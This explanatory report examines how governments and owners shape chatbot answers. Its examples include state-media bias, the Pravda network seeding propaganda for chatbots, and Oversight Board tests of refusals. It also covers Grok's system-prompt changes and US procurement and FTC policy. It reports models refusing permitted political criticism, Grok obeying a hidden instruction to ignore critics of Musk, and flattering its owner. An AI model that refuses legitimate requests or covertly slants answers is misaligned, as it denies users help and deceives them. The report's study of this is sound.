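A state has much more influence over a chatbot it regulates than over one it does not. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts.

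### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media have this effect in general, it should appear in other countries with little press freedom. Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries other than China where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live. This condition matters because text in a language such as Spanish comes from many countries, and no single government controls most of it.

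The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. An AI judge decided which of the two answers was more favourable to the country. The researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders. In countries with little press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable in the national language. In countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little between languages, or the English ones were slightly more favourable.

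This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in other ways. For example, models are trained on relatively little Turkmen or Tajik text, and might produce blander answers in those languages as a result. Two checks make this explanation less likely. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, and it appeared only with questions about the country itself, not with questions about China and the United States in the same languages.

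Companies have since replaced the models used in the original tests, so the researchers repeated several of the tests on newer models for a companion website. In 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. At −1, the countries would all fall exactly on a straight line, with answers becoming less favourable as press freedom rose. Every newer model still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The newer models had also memorised many more of the state phrases. Two years of development had not removed the bias, but the new correlation is no better evidence of its cause than the old one.

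The evidence does not yet include a search of the training data for state text from these other countries. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state media articles in 114 languages that such a search could use. It also reports that Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine, and that the two take opposite positions on Crimea. Training data that included both would therefore contain the Russian government's view on many subjects that Ukrainian state media seldom cover.

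Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional, but they explain why it may grow. State outlets are publicly funded and often free to read. Many independent newspapers charge for access, and the *New York Times* has sued to keep AI companies from using its work. A government that notices the effect on chatbots also has a new reason to publish more.

### Refusals to criticise foreign governments

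A foreign government's restrictions may also affect what a model will write. In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested this with ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked them in English, from Australia, to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States do not. The Board counted a flattering or neutral flyer as a refusal because it had asked for criticism.

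On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The averages hide large differences between models, and the Board gives both rates in its text for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
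| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both Gemini models, yet one refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. The Board accessed both through the same cloud service with the optional filters off. The gap therefore need not appear in every model from the same company.

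Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer against Cambodia's king. For almost all the requests about the Cambodian and Thai monarchs, its written reasoning mentioned criminal penalties and laws against insulting the king. Llama 4 Maverick refused to write any of the flyers against Xi or either king. But both models wrote all five flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, although Turkey also punishes such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of those five requests.

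Taiwan is another exception. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. For Claude Opus 4, the rates were 82.5% and 47.5%. Taiwan's laws cannot explain this, since the Board chose it as a place that does not punish political criticism.

### Possible causes of the refusals

The Board could not identify the cause, but some of its results narrow the possibilities. The models refused to give a political opinion at about the same rate for both groups (41%), and they refused nearly all requests involving violence, wherever the target was. The gap appeared only when the Board asked for critical material, whereas general caution about politics in repressive countries would have affected the opinions too.

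Concern about the user's safety may be part of the explanation. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer can get a protester arrested. Models also advised against protesting more often in restrictive places. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the responses that advised against protesting in restrictive places, compared with 12% for permissive places. Stated reasons are weak evidence of why a model acted, but here they fit the difference between flyers and limericks.

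A model could learn this caution from news reports about arrested critics, or from post-training that rewards it for avoiding harm. The Board suspects that weak tendencies come from the training text and that more consistent behaviour comes mainly from post-training. Companies may also have imposed some restrictions deliberately. The Board found no evidence that a government had asked for any of this, but outsiders would rarely know about such requests. This is one reason the Board wants companies to disclose them.

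DeepSeek's models are a separate case because Chinese law does apply to the company. All 60 of the clear opinions V3 gave about Chinese authorities were favourable, as were 84% of R1's. But only 2% of R1's opinions about Turkish authorities were favourable, so R1 was not favourable to repressive governments in general.

Whatever the cause, the refusals extend a restriction to people who are not subject to it. The Board gives the example of protesters in Brisbane, who can legally demonstrate against events in China or Saudi Arabia but might get less help from a chatbot with their protest materials.

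### How far the Board's results reach

Each model received only 80 different prompts, made up of two kinds of critical request about each of 40 targets, and the Board repeated each prompt five times. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board found that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The Board also chose the ten places itself, and other places might produce a different gap.

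Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and one of the ten models, Llama 4 Maverick, is Meta's. The trustees are independent of Meta, and an outside firm reviewed the study. The Board says Meta had no role in the research. The results show no sign of favouritism towards Llama 4 Maverick, since its refusal rate rose from zero to 30%. The Board's report does not include replies from the companies.

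The Board warns that its findings apply only to the versions it tested. It called the Claude models "Claude Opus 4" and "Claude Sonnet 4", but they were versions 4.1 and 4.5, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5. Newer models do not necessarily refuse less often. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused slightly more often than R1, the older DeepSeek model in the test. Only a repeat of the test would show whether the current models still treat the two groups of places differently.

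### The Pravda network

Russia provides the best-known case of a possible deliberate attempt to influence chatbots. In February 2024, Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, exposed a group of more than 190 websites, which researchers call the Pravda network, publishing pro-Russian material in many languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from other sources, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

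The Decoder reported that one of these sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Yet the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the intended audience was probably chatbots. People now call this tactic "LLM grooming". The evidence of intent is circumstantial, since it rests on the volume of articles and the lack of human readers.

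A developer may include such articles in a chatbot's training data, where they could have a lasting effect. A chatbot may also find them when it searches the web, in which case they affect only the answer it is writing. A link to a Pravda site in an answer is evidence that the chatbot found the site through a web search, but it does not show whether such articles were in the training data.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard had asked them about 15 false stories that the network spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The figure attracted wide attention, and European researchers soon challenged it.

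### Are gaps in reliable coverage a better explanation?

Their article, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. The researchers objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. They also said it had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

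They ran their own test on 22 April 2025 with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They wrote or borrowed 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four used the links to support the false claim. A third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of conflicting reports, which gives the sites more credit than they deserve.

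All 34 answers with Pravda links came from NewsGuard's very specific questions or the researchers' own obscure ones, and none came from the questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that the main problem is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find hardly anything except propaganda.

Data voids are a convincing explanation of when chatbots cite these sites, but much less convincing as evidence against deliberate seeding. The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But a propagandist would expect the most success on subjects that nobody else had covered, and could create such a subject by inventing a story. The researchers accept that people can create data voids artificially. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas,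 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots.

Russian operations also differ in whether they intend to influence chatbots. Lawfare contrasts the Pravda network with Storm-1516, an operation that set out to deceive human readers. Its false stories spread so widely that chatbots pick them up in searches and may repeat them as an unintended consequence.

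The 5% and 33% figures are hard to compare because the two groups used different questions, chatbots and scoring rules. The European study was also small, with 13 questions in English on a single day. It covered mainly the chatbots' answers and links, so it could not establish whether Pravda articles had affected any model's training.

### Tests from 2026

The Pravda network has continued to grow. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, a NewsGuard audit, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) counted nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025, which repeated 115 false claims. In April 2026, they asked the free version of Claude about ten recent pro-Kremlin claims. Claude repeated a false claim in three of 20 answers to questions that ordinary users might ask, and in two of ten answers to prompts that imitated a propagandist. It cited the Russian state outlet RT and three Pravda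 sites.

In one answer, Claude said that 450 Ukrainians died each month trying to cross a river into Hungary to avoid military service. The claim came from a Russian operation that had falsely attributed it to Human Rights Watch. Claude's sources were a Pravda site and an RT article that gave a different figure, 45 deaths in total.

NewsGuard presented this as a sharp deterioration, based on very small numbers. Claude gave false information in response to three of 45 prompts of all kinds in a similar test in May 2025, and five of 30 in April 2026. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The change in sources is more striking, because Claude had cited Pravda sites to support false claims only twice in seven earlier audits.

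Marc Faddoul, who directs the auditing group AI Forensics, suggested to NewsGuard that news coverage of the Pravda network may have contributed. Many articles that warn about the network link to its sites, and search engines tend to rank a page higher when more pages link to it. If he is right, these articles have unintentionally made the propaganda easier for chatbots to find.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a broader test with more reassuring results. NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search engines failed to challenge the stories more often than the chatbots did, with a search counted as a failure when all the relevant links on the first page repeated the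 falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both the chatbots and ordinary search engines.

The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. But NPR found such sites more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This supports the data void explanation but does not rule out that someone supplied the questionable sources on purpose.

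Google disputed NPR's method, saying many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and that such questions are rare. Anthropic said Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions NPR had shared, which removes those summaries but doesn't necessarily fix answers to similar questions.

NPR asked its questions only in English. In another NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. When asked questions typical of ordinary users, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Common official phrases, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

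ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi were exceptions to the gap between languages and did worse in English. The audit also found evidence of both kinds of influence. Mistral's chatbot cited Xinhua, a state news agency that publishes mainly for human readers, for a false story about a petition against Taiwan's president. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews for the same story, one of 13 fake news sites that Viginum says Chinese state media employees run. Those sites are meant to deceive, but Lin and Blachez do not show that they were aimed at chatbots.

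Some developers try to keep such material out. Mistral told NewsGuard that it removes disinformation sources from its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites from its chatbot's searches. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. Blocking sites can work against a network whose addresses are known. It would do much less against Chinese state-scripted text, because most of the copies Waight and colleagues found were on sites with no known link to the government or the news media.

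## Do company owners and elected governments steer chatbots too?

American companies don't have to follow content rules like China's, but their owners can still change how a chatbot answers political questions. Grok is the best-documented case, partly because it replies publicly on X, where other users notice strange answers. Since July 2025, the US government has also tried to influence chatbots' political answers, first as a buyer of AI and then as a consumer-protection regulator.

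### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X. The app displayed the model's reasoning, which referred to an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said one employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone, and that xAI undid the change when users pointed it out. He said xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. That policy helped expose the instruction, but by xAI's own account, one employee could change a public chatbot's political answers without anyone's approval.

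On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. Users who asked about subjects such as a baseball player's earnings got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk, who was born there, had often promoted. The next day, xAI confirmed outside computer scientists' suspicions, saying that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or explain the motive.

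xAI promised to require a review of every prompt change, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The first published version told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file, so outsiders can see when xAI edits the published prompt. They still have to trust xAI that the file matches the prompt the service is running. An employee who bypassed the review, as one did in May, would probably not update the public file.

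### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this false, complained that Grok was parroting "legacy media", and said he was working on it. On 4 July, he announced that Grok had improved significantly. That weekend, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated.

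On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts were public, so users noticed immediately. xAI deleted many of them, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text, and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate.

xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a different cause. It said an update to code that ran before the bot's own prompt had activated outdated instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, Grok therefore echoed extremist posts on X, and the underlying language model was not at fault. The company removed the code and published a new prompt.

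If this explanation is right, the public file did not contain all of Grok's instructions. Someone who checked it on 8 July would have found the line about politically incorrect claims, but apparently not the instructions that xAI later blamed. Outsiders could not test the explanation, because xAI did not release the code or records of the change. Nothing suggests that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, but the company had been deliberately changing Grok's political tone and evidently released the update without enough testing.

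### Answers that consulted or flattered Musk

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's. Simon Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The app showed that Grok had searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict before it answered "Israel".

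Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to do this. He suspected that Grok treated Musk's views as relevant to its own because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It then added and published an instruction that answers should come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

In this case, an owner's opinions could affect an answer without anyone ordering it. A reader of the published prompt could not have predicted the behaviour, because it came from the trained model. Users discovered it only because the app listed the searches.

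In November 2025, Grok began producing absurd praise of Musk, including claims that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ, as Uren recounts. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to provoke such answers. Uren found the episode hilarious but wrote that it raised doubts about Grok's answers on matters that affect Musk's interests. Bias would be much harder to notice in a slightly generous account of a Tesla safety investigation than in a claim about resurrection.

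### Changes that Musk announced

xAI described most of these episodes as mistakes. The clearest examples of owner steering are changes that Musk promised in public. On 10 July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low birth rates, a subject that Musk often raises.

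Reporters at the *New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok to measure the wider effect of xAI's updates. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. An owner can therefore change a chatbot's politics within days, but the results may be imprecise. The test does not measure which version was more accurate, since a move in either direction could bring an answer closer to the facts or further from them.

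The main controversy over Grok in early 2026 was about image editing rather than politics. Users had it undress women and children in photographs, and in January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it while British and European regulators opened investigations. xAI then restricted image editing. In February, xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for political criticism in the Oversight Board's tests that March, but the Board did not test how it handled criticism of Musk.

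### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that covers large language models bought by federal agencies. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order excludes models with "ideological biases or social agendas", including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said DEI was the order's main target.

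One of the order's examples is a fair example of a company's hidden choice making a chatbot less accurate. In early 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot generated images that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and admitted that it had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. No government had asked for the tuning, and Google had not told users about it.

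The order sets out two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates them. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells agencies how to carry out the president's policies. The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

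Under the second principle, ideological neutrality, models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A federal agency could therefore buy a chatbot that writes a partisan speech on request. A hidden system prompt that favoured one party would break the rule, but the same prompt might be allowed if users could easily read it.

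The two principles can conflict when parties disagree about a fact. A chatbot that says Trump lost the 2020 election is being truthful, but an official who believes he won may call the answer partisan. Vought's memo does not explain how to settle such a dispute.

### What vendors must show

The memo, issued in December 2025, covers every language model that an agency buys, including one built into other software. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those too. Agencies that use a free open-source model don't have to apply the contract rules but should check the model against the principles before using it.

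Every vendor must supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, risks and test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that needs more, especially for a chatbot that serves the public, can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. One method the memo suggests is to ask matching questions about opposing political subjects and compare the answers. A reseller may also have to disclose any prompts, filters or training it has added. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as weights.

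The optional requests also cover training outside the United States and any changes made to comply with the rules of "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". An agency could therefore ask a vendor about Chinese censorship, European law or the law of an American state. The list has no matching item for changes that the federal government requested, so an agency that wanted to know whether federal pressure had altered a model would have to add its own question.

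Contracts should make these requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. The agency can then terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory department-wide procedures that May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

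The memo sets no pass mark and provides no standard test, so agencies may reach different conclusions about the same model. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable or before extending them. Self-evaluation is a weak way to detect hidden bias, because a vendor has little reason to look for evidence that could lose it a sale. But it gives officials less direct control over individual answers than a government test would.

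The memo is less political than the order. Axios notes that "woke" appears in the memo only as part of the order's title, and that the requirements resemble those for other high-risk contracts.

### The FTC's proposed policy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, went beyond government purchases in July 2026. Its FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposes to apply an existing law to chatbots that companies sell to the public. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument:

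1. AI companies have told users, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect truthful answers, within the limits of the technology.
3. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other objective breaks that expectation and may be deceiving its customers.

The FTC gives the example of a company that secretly trains a model to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions, in order to correct what the company regards as historical injustices. Ordinary errors would not count, but a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often its chatbot makes them.

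A company can avoid liability by telling users truthfully what its model aims to do. The notice would have to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service might not be enough. Under this theory, the offence is hiding a slant, so a chatbot that openly advertised its politics could be legal.

Complying with a state law would not protect a developer from a deception claim by the FTC. For example, a developer might adjust a system that assesses loan applications because Colorado could hold it liable for discriminatory results. If the adjustment affected the results in ways that users did not expect, the FTC could treat it as deception unless the developer had disclosed it. The FTC argues that federal law overrides a state law that requires such conduct. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that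 the policy could reach companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

The FTC approved the request for comments 2–0, after Trump had removed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. In August it issued a related statement on disparate impact, according to *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* by the advocacy group Free Press. Disparate impact occurs when a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

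Even a final version would only explain how the FTC reads existing law. To act against a company, the commission would still have to bring a case and show that a representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material.

### Who decides what is neutral?

The case for these measures is that users cannot protect themselves from a bias they can't see. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, treats the integrity of AI answers as a consumer-protection issue because people rely on them for legal, financial and medical matters. The FTC's reasoning would seem to cover a Chinese chatbot whose maker promised accurate answers while training it to repeat official positions on Taiwan. It could also cover Grok's hidden instruction to ignore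 sources critical of Musk.

A rule that required only disclosure would not need an official definition of the truth, because an investigator would compare what a company told users with what it told the model. But the FTC's proposal is about the suppression of accuracy, so to show that an answer is distorted, the commission has to decide what an undistorted answer would have been. This is easy when Gemini draws the wrong person as pope, but much harder when the question is the extent to which past discrimination explains present differences in income.

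Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) opposed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal in a joint comment. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models as speech. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) adds that the FTC has not identified a single consumer deceived by such a distortion.

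The government's own documents partly support the worry about who defines neutrality. The order on "woke AI" lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts of DEI, which it calls a destructive ideology. Researchers disagree about how common and important both are, so treating them as ideology takes a side in a dispute about evidence. Tech Policy Press complains that in its statement, the FTC repeatedly imagines companies indoctrinating users with progressive ideas. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also said public comments would help the commission write a policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

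The proposal concerns undisclosed distortions, and an accurate account of slavery is not one. Free Press therefore goes too far when it says the FTC could penalise a company because its model included information about such a historical injustice. The greater danger is that companies may avoid any answer to a disputed question that an official could call ideological. Arnold & Porter expect companies to argue that terms such as "objectivity" are so vague that they give officials almost unlimited discretion.

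Courts could limit that discretion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. That case concerned social media, and the law on chatbot answers is less settled. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC would probably reply that it is punishing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

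The purchasing rules are easier to defend legally, since a government can generally choose what it buys. They could still affect ordinary users if a company decided that offering everyone one politically cautious model was cheaper than making a separate federal version. Federal agencies also buy Grok, under a September 2025 agreement with xAI, so the ban on hidden partisan judgments applies to Musk's company as much as to Google. Consistent enforcement would be a useful sign of neutrality.

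### Leverage over companies

A government can also influence a company without making rules about its chatbot's answers. If officials can delay a product or keep it off the market, the company has a reason to avoid annoying them, and it can easily change how its chatbot describes a president.

The US government gained more leverage over chatbot developers in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give it early access to their most advanced models. Just Security points out that the order created no compulsory licence and that courts would quickly block one without a basis in statute. But on 12 June, after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.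 *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system because of these actions.

The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, describes the government's action against Anthropic as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon apparently triggered the action by reporting a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, and Transformer could not tell whether the government was acting on a safety concern or trying to crush a company it disliked. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the export rules are a strained legal basis for the action.

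The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework's rules in early August but declined to publish them. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the rules cover, who can read them, or whether they stop a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that later administrations will use any such point of control as a political tool, whatever its original purpose.

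These accounts describe disputes about security, release dates and legal authority, and none contains evidence that the leverage changed a chatbot's political answers. In the Oversight Board's March 2026 tests, some American models readily wrote protest flyers against Trump, which suggests that their developers were not shielding him then. But those tests came before the June action, and nobody has published a comparison of answers before and after it.

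Such a change would also be hard to prove. Companies update their models often, and a milder answer about Trump could come from new training data, a general attempt to sound neutral, or a wish to please officials. The companies' internal messages would be much better evidence of the reason than the chatbots' answers.

### How this differs from control in China

In the American cases, as with Chinese censorship, users cannot see who influenced an answer, but the consequences for a company that refuses to cooperate are very different.

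| | Chinese government | US government | Owner of an American chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Binding political rules for public chatbots | Terms for federal contracts, and a proposed reading of consumer law | None needed, since the owner gives the orders |
| Penalties | Warning, forced correction, suspension or prosecution | Loss of a contract or, under the FTC's theory, a deception case | Staff who refuse may lose their jobs |
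| Courts | Answer to the Communist Party and offer little protection | Can block an agency and hear claims under the First Amendment | Intervene only if the owner breaks a law or contract |
| Press scrutiny | The state censors domestic reporting | Reporters and advocacy groups criticise openly | The same, with users often first to spot a problem |
| Rival products | Competitors must follow the same rules | Companies may sell other versions to private customers | Users can switch to a chatbot with another owner |
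| Visibility to users | The rules are public, but refusals need not mention them | The order and FTC proposal are public, but the framework for advanced models is secret | xAI publishes some prompts, but not its training data |

Rival chatbots may be the most useful protection against steering. When "white genocide" appeared in Grok's answers, anyone could ask ChatGPT or Claude about South Africa and get an answer that Musk had not influenced. In China, DeepSeek and Qwen restrict answers differently, but neither may lawfully give the public an account of Tiananmen that the state prohibits. Competition would protect users in the United States less if one official could threaten every major developer at once. A secret licensing system therefore matters even without evidence that anyone has used it to change political answers.

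Courts protect a company only if it is willing to sue. An American developer might have a strong First Amendment case and still give in, because it needs federal contracts or cannot afford to delay a new model until the case ends. If it complied privately, no judge would examine the demand. A Chinese developer has far less choice, because the law sets out its duties and it needs approval to launch.

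Reporters quickly exposed problems with Grok, but each discovery depended on something visible: a line of displayed reasoning, a list of searches, or replies so odd that users shared them. Reporters would have had much more trouble detecting a small change to the model's training that affected only questions about Musk's companies. American law generally lets an owner make such a change, and no regulator has to approve it. In that respect, Musk has more personal discretion over Grok than the head of DeepSeek has over its chatbot, because the head of DeepSeek must also satisfy the Chinese state.

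## Do users notice, and when is trust reasonable?

Users noticed several of the changes to Grok, but a missing fact or a slight slant is much harder to detect. Surveys suggest that many people use chatbots despite having doubts about them.

### Stated trust and actual use

In June 2026, the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, respondents trusted models from their own country most. Overall, Japanese models were the most trusted, with American models just behind, while Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, gives net scores (the share who trust a country's models minus the share who distrust them) of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United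 States and −8 for China. No Japanese chatbot is used internationally nearly as much as ChatGPT, so the scores probably reflect opinions of each country more than experience with its models.

Outside the United States, 19% of respondents said they did not trust an American model, but most of that 19% were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, so some of this distrust may concern privacy rather than the accuracy of answers.

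Other surveys measure different kinds of trust, so their results are hard to compare. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), an average of 29% of people across six countries said they trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Gemini and 12% each for Copilot and Meta AI. Most other brands scored below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them. Laughlin's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) uses data from the polling company Morning Consult, which asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing". Laughlin found that trust was falling while use rose, although trust was growing outside English-speaking countries.

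In a 2025 survey by the University of South Carolina, half of American adults had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for work or study, up from 43% in late 2024. Respondents had more confidence in AI tools than in political parties or the media, but lack of trust was the main reason people gave for avoiding ChatGPT.

People also disagree about which government should oversee AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States to regulate AI (The National, 2025). Stanford HAI (2026), drawing on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

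### How Chinese users compare DeepSeek and ChatGPT

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and on affective trust, the feeling that it understands and supports them. DeepSeek led slightly on cognitive trust (3.58 to 3.50) and more clearly on affective trust (3.44 to 3.18).

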